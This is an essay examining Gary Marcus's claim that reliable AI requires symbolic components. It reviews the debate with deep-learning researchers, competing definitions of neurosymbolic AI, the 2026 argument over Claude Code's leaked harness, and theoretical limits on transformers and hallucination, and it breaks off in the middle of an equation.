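# Does Trustworthy AI Need Symbolic Components?

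## The claim that reliable AI needs explicit symbols

Since the 1950s, researchers have built artificial intelligence in two main ways. In symbolic AI, people write rules and facts in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. Machine learning systems learn from examples, and the dominant kind today is the neural network. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has argued since the 1990s that standard neural networks lack something essential. In recent years he has also argued that AI built from them alone will never be dependable enough to trust. He thinks a trustworthy system also needs the machinery of symbolic AI. Several of the people who invented modern neural networks think he is wrong, and some who agree with him have different reasons.

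### Networks, symbols and variables

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. It turns input numbers into output numbers through connected units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on a result. During training, backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error on an example, and the weight is shifted slightly to reduce that error. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. Much of the dispute concerns what happens outside the training distribution, which is the range of cases that the training examples represent.

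A symbol is a pattern that encodes something for another system to use, such as the string of binary digits that stands for a letter inside a computer. The more important idea is symbol manipulation, which Marcus (2020) defines in *The Next Decade in AI* using school algebra. In the equation y = x + 2, the letters x and y are variables. Particular numbers, such as 3, are instances. Setting x to 3 is binding, and adding 2 is an operation over the variable. The equation applies to every number, so a program that contains it gives the right answer for seven million without having been shown that number. Marcus's own example is the processor instruction that shifts a row of bits by one place. It works the same way from its first use, because engineers defined it for every bit and it involves no learning.

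### A network that cannot copy

Marcus illustrates the contrast with the function f(x) = x, which returns its input. Suppose a network is trained only on even four-digit binary numbers, which all end in 0. The input 0010 goes with the output 0010, 1000 with 1000, and so on. A person immediately sees the pattern and will extend it to any string. The network learns the training pairs and handles other even numbers, but it fails on odd ones.

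| Input | Output under f(x) = x | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The cause is the training procedure. The weights leading into an output unit change only in response to that unit's errors. The correct answer for the rightmost unit was always 0, so training pushed it towards 0 whatever the input. Backpropagation also changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the rightmost input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed.

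Marcus first published this result in 1998, for multilayer perceptrons trained by backpropagation, a simple kind of network in which each layer of units feeds the next. Adding layers, or units within a layer, made no difference. He adds that the outcome in each case depends heavily on how the experimenter encodes the problem. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and his 2020 case against GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, relies on test sentences, not on this experiment.

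The example is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. The four training pairs fit "copy every digit" and "copy three digits, then write 0" equally well, so the network's answer was consistent with its training data. The network lacked the human inclination to treat all positions alike, which engineers can build in without adding a symbolic module. If the network uses the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do when they process images, what it learns about copying one digit also applies to the next. Marcus himself praises convolution as a useful piece of built-in knowledge. One could call this weight sharing either a disguised operation over a variable or ordinary network design, and the example gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

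Today's language models copy digit strings easily, but this does not answer Marcus's argument, because their training text contains copying of every digit in every position. Testing his argument requires cases that were left out of training, which are much harder to construct for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### The argument of 2020

*The Next Decade in AI* is a long paper and the central line of reasoning is short. In condensed form it runs:

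1. People should not trust an AI system that they cannot count on to behave reliably.
2. Behaving reliably in the open world takes abstract knowledge, which holds for whole classes of things, including things outside the training distribution.
3. Symbol manipulation is the only known machinery that represents and manipulates such knowledge reliably.
4. Therefore AI that people can trust needs symbol manipulation among its tools.

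Marcus says in a footnote that reliability is only one of many prerequisites for trust, along with values and good engineering practice. A perfectly reliable system could still serve someone's harmful goals.

His example of abstract knowledge is that if a bottle holding liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape. This is true for any color or size of bottle and any drink, including one not yet invented. A system that has merely stored many particular bottles is not guaranteed to get the next one right. But systems differ in how often they need to go beyond their training distribution, and a warehouse robot may meet few surprises in a year. A developer can also try to widen the training distribution until hardly anything falls outside it, which is roughly what the large AI companies have done since.

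The argument depends mostly on the word "known". Marcus observes that practically all the world's software ran on variables and operations, and that as of 2020 nobody had shown him a network that could handle abstract knowledge in some other way. He does not prove that no network could. This is a respectable kind of argument, but a single good counterexample would refute it, and he words his conclusion accordingly. He calls hybrid systems a conjectured prerequisite for "safely arriving at robust intelligence", and says it is his "strong bet" that any robust system will contain some mechanism for binding variables. He also leaves open where the symbols must be, since "in our toolkit" could mean inside the trained model or in ordinary software beside it.

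Symbols alone would not be enough either, because operations over variables don't give a system a way to learn. The first of the paper's four parts is therefore a hybrid architecture, in which networks learn from data and symbolic machinery handles abstractions. Marcus points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves and played worse without the search.

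The next part is a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, on top of a built-in framework for time, space and causality. He concedes that the record here is discouraging. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in logic, took thousands of person-years, and most researchers who know of it regard it as a failure. Yet Cyc is also his best example of reasoning, the third part. After its engineers translated the story of *Romeo and Juliet* into logic by hand, it could draw subtle inferences about who believed what at which moment.

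The fourth part is what Marcus calls cognitive models, which are running records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes. If you tell someone that a shelf holds two books and that you have added one, they picture three. Marcus calls the need for such internal models the "strongest, most central claim" of the paper. It is separable from the claim about symbols, since a reader can accept that a reliable system must keep track of the shelf and still doubt that it needs explicit variables to do so.

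### From a theory of mind to a program for AI

The argument began in psychology. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus held that human thought depends on abstract relationships between variables. Some of his evidence came from a 1999 study in which he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta". The babies recognized the same pattern in syllables they had not heard in training. Marcus summarized the book in a 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*. He had divided network models of the mind into those with parts that correspond to variables and operations and those without, and he reported that the models with such parts were the ones that captured the facts of human language. Part of the book's purpose was to show that one could build symbol manipulation out of neurons, so it was not a case against neural networks as such.

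*Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, drew advice for engineers from the psychology. It recommended an order of work that was nearly the reverse of the industry's. Engineers would start with systems that represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people, then add strong methods of reasoning, connect these to perception and language, and only then build a learning system that uses all of it.

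The best-known confrontation came on December 23, 2019, when Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), at Bengio's institute in Montreal. The debate was civil. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that the two found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. They continued to disagree in writing, and the organizers' page, Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists two posts from each man by December 27, including one about Bengio's definition of deep learning.

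The definition of deep learning mattered because it determined who had won the argument. According to Marcus's later account in MIT Technology Review, Bengio had said that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under that definition, a network with built-in variables would still be deep learning, so the two could agree on a design but disagree over whose idea it was. They also disagreed on substance, about how much prior knowledge to build in. Bengio accepted convolution, which takes "three lines of code", but worried about adding much more than that. Marcus thought the amount hardly mattered if it made learning easier.

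### Others who want symbols

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Marcus and Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, restate the claim and list six weaknesses of purely neural models: poor structured reasoning, heavy data requirements, difficulty adding expert knowledge, opacity, lack of guarantees, and poor performance when conditions drift away from the training data (Belle and Marcus, 2026). The point about guarantees differs most from Marcus's older arguments. A network computes probabilities over possible outputs, and nothing in that computation rules out an output that breaks a safety constraint. Even a network that is right 99.9 percent of the time offers no assurance about the remaining cases, whereas a rule that blocks forbidden outputs does. Belle and Marcus concede that a network trained to follow a logical rule may still break it after training. They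 conclude that neurosymbolic AI, a loose name for systems that combine networks with symbolic components, is "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, of City St George's, University of London, has a background in logic. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, Garcez (2025) assumes that neural networks must be the foundation of AI and wants symbols chiefly for inspecting and correcting them. In his proposed cycle, developers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason formally about what it has learned, and put the corrected knowledge back before training continues. He expects this to yield provably sound reasoning, fairness requirements that developers can state in logic, explanations for users, and smaller networks that need less data and energy. The proposal is more a research program than a finished result, and its main worked example, a network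 that predicts problem gambling, is much smaller than a language model.

Luís Lamb, a frequent co-author of Garcez, shares much of this outlook. Belle and Marcus cite a 2023 paper by the pair for the idea that one purpose of neurosymbolic research is to understand how symbols emerge. Marcus drew a more technical reason from earlier work by Garcez, Lamb and the logician Dov Gabbay. As he summarizes it, conventional networks resemble engines for propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". They have no good way to represent statements with "every" and "some", and general knowledge consists largely of such statements.

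Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a *Nature* feature of November 2025, cites a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The vast majority did not think neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, and most thought extensive use of symbolic AI would be necessary. The survey is evidence of opinion, and it concerns intelligence rather than reliability, so it leaves open whether a system well short of human-level intelligence could do its job reliably without symbolic AI.

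### The case against building symbols in

Opponents most often quote *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton found the same pattern in field after field over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and pleases them. Then progress flattens out, and a cruder method that uses more computing power eventually overtakes theirs. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and deep learning went further in the same direction. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only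 general methods of search and learning, and let those discover the contents of the world. He named space and objects among the things not to build in, and these are close to what Marcus and Davis wanted to start with.

Marcus replied that these are closed problems. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while common sense has neither. This reply was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because language models have since made large gains on open-ended tasks through scale. But Sutton's history still has a weakness, because his target is knowledge that people put in by hand, which is not the same thing as symbols. The search that won at chess applies explicit rules to explicit board positions, so it is symbol manipulation by Marcus's definition, and it is one of the winning methods in Sutton's history. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, combines a neural network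 with a symbolic tree of moves. Sutton still held his view in 2025, when he told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", more or less equating the symbolic with the handmade.

Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, has a more fundamental objection to symbols. In a 2015 talk at Stanford, he compared them to the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once thought filled space and carried light. He seems to have meant that because people hear and speak in symbols, theorists wrongly assume that they must think in symbols too. Hinton has also likened work on hybrids to clinging to gasoline engines in the age of the electric car. Both remarks are as reported by Marcus, who attended the 2015 talk and complains that Hinton gave no real argument. Hinton favors representing ideas as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and letting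 the network compute on those directly.

Yann LeCun, the third of the group, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. The usual reason for this worry is that backpropagation relies on calculating how a tiny change in a weight would change the error. A symbolic step that outputs either "true" or "false" typically does not respond to tiny changes, so it provides no information about how to adjust the weights. This is a serious obstacle to placing symbols inside a network during training, but not to running a symbolic program alongside a network that is already trained.

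Bengio's position is between the two camps. He agreed with Marcus that existing networks generalize poorly beyond their training distribution, and in the debate he discussed letting networks pass variables by name, as programming languages do. But he expected the solution to come from within deep learning. In a passage Marcus quotes at length, Bengio bet that networks could come to perform something like symbolic computation on a very different substrate. They would share some human limits, such as managing only a few levels of nesting, but they would learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that slowed classical symbolic programs.

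### Three replies that need different evidence

Opponents of Marcus's claim make at least three different arguments, though these often sound like one. Each could be right even if the others fail.

One reply is that with enough data and computing power, errors become so rare that the lack of explicit symbols stops mattering. Danny Lange put a version of this to Marcus in the MIT Technology Review conversation, arguing that a network with enough data and the right architecture learns abstractions that humans cannot interpret but that solve a wide range of tasks. If scale is enough, larger models should improve on problems that differ from anything in their training, and not only on problems that more training data covers. Abstractions that nobody can interpret might make AI reliable, but they would not provide explanations, and people who want trustworthy AI often want both.

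A second reply is that tools are enough. A language model can write a short program, run it in an ordinary interpreter and report the result, without any change to the network itself. Whether this refutes Marcus or vindicates him depends on where one thinks the symbols have to be. Belle and Marcus count code interpreters inside language-model systems as a neurosymbolic approach, though they note some debate over whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic engine. The interpreter faithfully executes whatever program it receives, so the quality of the result still depends on how well the network translated the problem into code.

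The remaining reply, and the one closest to Bengio's bet, is that learned structure is enough, because training alone can produce mechanisms that bind variables and operate on them. To establish this, researchers have to examine the network's internals, since a network might reach correct answers by some other route. Marcus said in 2020 that if the parts of a successful network turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, he would count that as a victory for both networks and symbol manipulation. If nothing in it corresponded to them, he would count that as a defeat for symbols. The rule is fair, but a network that learned its own symbols would remove much of the reason for building them in by hand, as Marcus advises engineers to do, even though it would support his theory of what reliable intelligence requires.

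## What counts as neurosymbolic, and whether the claim can be proved wrong

When a language model gets a sum right by writing a short program and running it, Marcus and his critics can both count the result as support for their view. Deciding between them requires an agreed definition of a neurosymbolic system, which the field lacks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) review 172 papers from 2017 to 2024 and complain that researchers often apply the term to methods with no structured symbolic part. Delvecchio and colleagues reserve it for networks joined to solvers, logical rules or descriptions of how actions change a situation. Other researchers use a much narrower definition, or one that excludes almost nothing.

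### Definitions from narrow to broad

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, offer a definition in the form of an equation:

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_{\Omega'} l(\varphi,\omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\, dm(\omega)$$

In the formula, φ stands for a sentence in logic, and the paper's example is that someone is happy only if they have coffee or a publication. An interpretation, ω, gives each symbol in the sentence a value, such as happy true, coffee true, publication false. Three true-or-false symbols allow eight interpretations, and Ω′ is the set of interpretations to add over. The logic function l is, in the simplest case, 1 if the sentence holds under an interpretation and 0 if it doesn't. The belief function b is the weight that a network with parameters θ gives to that interpretation. In the example, the network takes a camera image from a mathematics department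 and estimates a probability for each of the three symbols. The last term, dm(ω), specifies how to add over the interpretations, and with eight of them the integral is just a sum.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.8 to happiness, 0.5 to coffee and 0.2 to a publication, and treats them as independent. The sentence is false in only one case, a happy person with neither coffee nor a publication, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other seven cases add up to 0.68, which is the probability that the sentence is true. The logic ensures that the sum includes the right cases, but it doesn't improve the network's estimates.

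De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into the equation by varying the logic and the belief function. Some of these systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They chose what they call the "stricter interpretation" of "neurosymbolic", which they take from Garcez and Lamb and which dominates the field's own journal and conference. A chatbot that writes a Python script and reports the output does not easily fit the equation, because it runs one program and does not weigh the possible interpretations of a sentence.

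The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a looser scheme with six types of system in a 2020 lecture. The descriptions below follow the summary in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023), and all the examples except the first come from *Towards Cognitive AI Systems* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

| Kautz's notation | How the parts fit together | Example |
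|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A language model that translates a sentence |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program consults a network | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses networks to judge positions |
| Neuro;Symbolic | A network and a symbolic program do different parts of a task | IBM's NVSA, in which a network reads a visual puzzle and a symbolic reasoner works out the rule |
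| Neuro:Symbolic → Neuro | Developers put symbolic knowledge into the training data | A network that learned symbolic mathematics |
| Neuro with subscript Symbolic | Logical rules shape the network as it learns | Logic Tensor Networks, where rules act as soft constraints in training |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network reasons logically at certain points | Neural Logic Machines |

An ordinary language model belongs in the first row, so a definition of "neurosymbolic" that includes that row can't separate Marcus's side from the other. Wan and colleagues leave it out and keep the other five types. Kautz has since moved towards tools, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need" as work in the field.

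*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent and broadest definition, in which the symbolic component can be "any computer program", including one that a language model uses as a tool. Its co-authors include Garcez and Lamb, whose stricter wording De Smet and De Raedt had adopted a year earlier. The paper places systems on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurances scale, for instance, runs from networks trained without any stated requirements to networks whose design guarantees that such requirements are met. These scales are probably more useful to an engineer than a yes-or-no label, but they are less useful for testing Marcus's claim, since every AI system has a place on them, including one with no explicit symbols.

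Belle and Marcus's footnote leaves open the hardest case, which is whether a Python interpreter counts in "just the same way" as a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and determines whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it. If it reports that none does, it has ruled out every possible assignment. The solver therefore provides a method of reasoning, while the interpreter exactly executes a method that the language model had to come up with.

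### The Claude Code dispute

In 2026 this question of definition became a public argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that manages its context, tools and permissions. At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published the harness's source code, which was half a million lines long according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

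In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus wrote that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic," not because of scaling. He based this on one file, print.ts, which he described as the product's kernel. By his account, it has 3,167 lines of code, largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He took it to show that Anthropic had found language models too erratic for exact pattern matching and had gone back to classical symbolic AI.

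Developers who mapped the source describe print.ts differently. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the code, the file runs the product in "headless" mode, in which another program operates it without the interactive screen. Many of its branches sort incoming messages, such as those that interrupt the current turn, end the session or swap the model. The guide locates the core of the agent in a different file, query.ts, which contains a 1,729-line loop. On each pass, the loop calls the model, runs any tools the model requests and adds the results to the conversation. It stops when the model requests no more tools or a limit is reached. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) calls the same loop the heart of the product, and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* adds that both interactive and headless sessions use it.

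*Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives the number 486 as a figure for cyclomatic complexity, which measures how many independent paths run through a piece of code. Engineers use it to find code that is hard to test. The number is not a count of rules about how to program well, as Marcus's account suggests it is. Marcus also concedes in a footnote that the symbolic part of Claude Code "is a mess".

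Most of the programmers who replied to his post disputed the label. One noted that companies had wrapped language models in rules almost from the start, and that the check for forbidden content around GPT-3 used simple string matching. Others objected that if sorting messages makes a product neurosymbolic, so does checking a password when someone logs in to ChatGPT.

Marcus picked a poor example, but his broader point is stronger. The loop in query.ts and the permission checks around it are also symbolic code. The security firm Mint Security likewise says that, beyond the raw capability of the model, the real difference between coding tools is in their harnesses. A coding agent can also compile its code and run tests on it, which Chiatti and colleagues count as an assurance that a language model lacks by itself. They add that the result still depends on which tools the model picks and how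 it combines their output, and that both steps are often brittle.

Neither side in this exchange supplied a comparison. Marcus's post attributes the quality of Claude Code to its rules, but he does not compare it with the same model under simpler rules, or with a weaker model under the same ones. An experiment could run a strong model and a weak one, each in the full harness and in a bare loop with the same tools. The rest of the harness would explain little if the strong model did about as well in the bare loop, and a lot if the weak model nearly caught up with the strong one in the full harness. A large effect is quite possible, because the same model's scores on some benchmarks change markedly with the harness.

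Even then, if-then rules would not deserve all the credit, because part of the harness is neural. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code uses Haiku, a smaller Anthropic language model, to condense it. To isolate the effect of the symbolic parts, an experimenter would have to remove them one kind at a time.

### Two earlier vindications

Marcus had claimed vindication on similar grounds in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, an essay about reasoning models from OpenAI and xAI. As Belle and Marcus summarize the argument, AI companies increasingly put code interpreters inside their systems but don't always acknowledge it, so people credit language models with reasoning abilities that depend partly on symbolic tools.

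Here it is much easier to separate the tool's contribution from the model's, because an experimenter can switch the interpreter off. Song, Yue and Zhang used this kind of design when they gave Python interpreters and scratchpads to three language models and their reasoning counterparts. They tested the models on puzzles from an Apple study that had questioned whether written-out reasoning helps. If a model solves more puzzles with the interpreter than without it, the interpreter contributed to the gain. The model contributed too, since it had to work out which program would solve the puzzle. But such a gain doesn't show whether the network needs symbols inside it, which is what Marcus and Bengio argued about.

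The third case involves a person rather than a system. In January 2026, Marcus reported in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun had joined "what sounds like a neurosymbolic AI company" working on reasoning and world models. A world model is a representation of how things are and how they change, which a system uses to predict and plan. Marcus called LeCun's move a complete reversal, citing the resemblance between the company's announced mission and his own 2020 blueprint.

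This is much weaker evidence than a working product. A world model can be an ordinary trained network, so an interest in world models does not imply an interest in symbols. A reader of the post added that researchers leaving language models behind is better evidence of disappointment with language models than of the merits of what they move to. Whatever LeCun now believes, his choice of employer can't show whether symbolic components make AI more reliable. To find out, the company would have to build a system and test it with and without those components.

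### The charge of retreat

Critics say the thesis shifts across these episodes. They understood the original thesis to be that networks need symbols built in and that language models are the wrong approach. Claude Code is supposed to vindicate the thesis that successful products contain ordinary code around a language model, which they say nobody denied. In online discussion of the 2025 essay, one critic called this a motte-and-bailey, meaning a bold claim that its defender replaces with a safe one when challenged.

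Marcus answers that he never asked anyone to abandon deep learning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that researchers should treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". He also denies that he regards the use of harnesses as a failure by the AI companies. In a post on X quoted by traeai, he cites his essays on Claude Code and o3 as evidence that he welcomes their use. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) reports a slightly different complaint, that companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while still saying publicly that scaling alone will work.

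The answer rebuts the charge that he changed his mind. He was asking for hybrids in 2018, and his 2020 paper left open where the symbols should go. But this consistency doesn't show that his claim is specific enough to test. In 2020 he also asked for much more than a program that routes messages: he wanted large stores of abstract knowledge, machinery for reasoning with it, and running models of the situation. He accepts this, and writes that Claude Code implements only the first of his four parts.

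If the definition of a symbolic component is wide enough, the claim that trustworthy AI needs one can't be proved wrong. In another post that traeai quotes, Marcus credited Claude Code with "53 symbolic tools, 500,000 lines of symbolic code". That total includes the code that logs users in, reconnects after a dropped connection and draws the screen. If all of it counts, every AI product is neurosymbolic, because no language model can run without a program that feeds it text, selects each next word from the model's probabilities and displays the result.

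If "neurosymbolic" is defined widely enough, it covers every AI product, including untrustworthy ones such as chatbots that invent court cases. The label then can't explain why some products are more reliable than others or help anyone decide what to build. A wide definition also makes it easy to credit the symbolic components for every success and blame the neural network for every failure.

Only a trustworthy system without symbolic components could disprove Marcus's claim that trustworthy AI needs them. The claim can therefore be proved wrong only if there is some possible system that everyone would agree lacks symbolic components. Three versions of the claim meet this condition, and different evidence bears on each.

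### Three versions and what would refute them

The *model version* holds that engineers must build symbol manipulation into the model itself before training. A network with no such mechanism would refute this version if it worked without tools and remained reliable on problems outside its training distribution. Experimenters could test this with longer sequences, new names or new combinations kept out of training. One failed network wouldn't prove the model version, since a later network might succeed, but failures that persisted as networks grew would support it.

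Supporters of the model version would have to say before the test which mechanisms count as built in. Every transformer has attention, an operation that moves information from one position in a text to another, and supporters might be tempted to call this variable binding after a transformer had passed. A network that passed by using variables it had learned in training would also refute the model version, though not Marcus's wider theory of intelligence.

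The *system version* of the claim is that an explicit symbolic component must do part of the reasoning or checking while the system runs, though the model may be a plain network. One can exclude ordinary code by requiring the component to compute or check something about the content of the task, or about an action the system is about to take. Lean, the program that checks proofs in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, clearly qualifies. So do a Python interpreter when a model uses it to calculate an answer, and the part of Claude Code that decides whether a command needs the user's approval. A login screen does not qualify, nor does the branch in print.ts that ends a session.

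A single system with no qualifying component would refute the system version of the claim if it did demanding work for a long time and stayed below an error rate fixed in advance. The success of hybrid systems can't prove the claim, because it shows only that symbolic checks help, not that they are necessary. A counterexample may be slow to appear even if it is possible. Tools are cheap and customers like them, so companies have little reason to sell a model without any, and researchers will mostly have to run the test in laboratories with the tools switched off.

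The standard for success also has to be about results. If "trustworthy" means, among other things, that a machine has proved the system will meet a formal specification, then trustworthy AI needs a verifier almost by definition, and no record of good performance without one could count against the claim. Some customers may reasonably demand such a proof, but their demand does not show that a network without a verifier makes more mistakes.

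The *usefulness version* is the most modest and probably the most practical. It holds that adding explicit symbolic components improves reliability enough to justify their cost. It does not claim they are necessary, so a reliable pure network would not refute it. A fair comparison would refute it for a given class of tasks if the symbolic component brought no improvement, or if spending the same money on a larger model or more training improved reliability as much. The result could easily differ between tasks, for example between tax calculations and casual conversation.

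The comparison is fair only if the people who built the hybrid have no influence over the tasks. Delvecchio and colleagues found that neurosymbolic papers tend to evaluate new methods on toy problems tailored to those methods' features, and they consider such tests unsuitable for drawing conclusions. The comparison should also measure running time and engineering time. When Wan and colleagues profiled three small research systems a few years ago, the symbolic work took 45, 52 and 92 percent of the running time. In IBM's puzzle solver, which had the largest share, moving from 2×2 to 3×3 puzzles made the whole run about five times longer. By contrast, *Inside Claude Code* attributes to the model most of the roughly 3.5 seconds between Claude Code's startup and the first words of a reply. Claude Code's symbolic part mainly takes engineering time, since people must write and maintain half a million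 lines of code, and a comparison would have to weigh that time against any gain in reliability.

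## Mathematical results on the limits of networks and of symbolic reasoning

The model version and the system version are both claims about what trustworthy AI needs. A proof could settle such a claim for all future networks, which experiments on existing ones can't do. Chiatti and colleagues believe a 2026 theorem about memory is such a proof, and conclude from it that symbolic approaches "will remain essential". Older and better-tested theorems cover what transformers can compute and how often language models must state falsehoods, and some theorems show that symbolic reasoning has limits too.

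### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, so a longer input means more work per layer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that theorists therefore compare transformers with circuits of fixed depth. Circuits in the relevant class, TC$^0$, consist of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, but the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path from input to output, must stay fixed.

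To prove that a transformer fits in this class, theorists build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join the circuits together. They need MAJORITY gates because attention takes averages. The usual proof assumes that the network stores each number in roughly log n bits, enough to count the n positions in the text. In *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024), David Chiang showed that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

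Suppose one of five cups hides a ball, and the input is a long list of swaps. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states (here five) and updates its state with each item it reads, can track the ball. Yet no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC$^0$ equals the seemingly larger class NC$^1$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

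This limit is conditional, because nobody has proved that TC$^0$ is smaller than the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats it only as evidence that one pass can't decide whether two points are connected. The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound. For any fixed length, a large enough network can solve the problem, so the theorem doesn't show at what length a particular model will start to lose track of the ball.

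### What written steps add

The limits change when the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, as reasoning models do. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more a model can compute as the number of steps grows, assuming the standard conjectures about complexity classes. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta review.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
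|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the one for the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the proof, each token that the transformer writes records one step of such a machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up all the past moves, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote at that step. This lookup needs an exact match between two numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal get by turning each number into a vector so that the inner product of two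 vectors is 1 only if the numbers are equal.

This is very close to what Marcus asks for. A position on the tape works like a variable, the symbol there is its value, and the same lookup works for every position. Merrill and Sabharwal build this lookup from ordinary network parts, with a slightly generalized form of normalization and an idealized form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax attention, the kind used in practice, also suffices when the number of written steps is unlimited. Writing out steps increases running time, since each written token takes another pass through the network.

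### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These proofs use weights chosen by hand. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a family of models that can't represent the right answer from a model that could represent it but fits badly. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are an example of the first. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after both, and training can't bring its error rate below one half.

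Marcus's copying network had the opposite problem. Weights that connect each input to its own output would copy every digit, but training on even numbers didn't produce them.

Models can learn through training to count letters correctly by working step by step, even when a quick answer would be wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, so spelling it out gives the model the individual letters. But training may not find other mechanisms, even though it found this one, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to trained models a "central challenge" for the field. Measured failures on long puzzles are likewise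 evidence about what training found, not about what transformers can represent.

### Must language models hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a limit that does not depend on the transformer architecture. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that the training text has no errors and that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance. Learning to predict text, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities.

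The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to statements that were not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and there are 364 wrong birthdays for every correct one, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

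Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". With probability at least 99 percent,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

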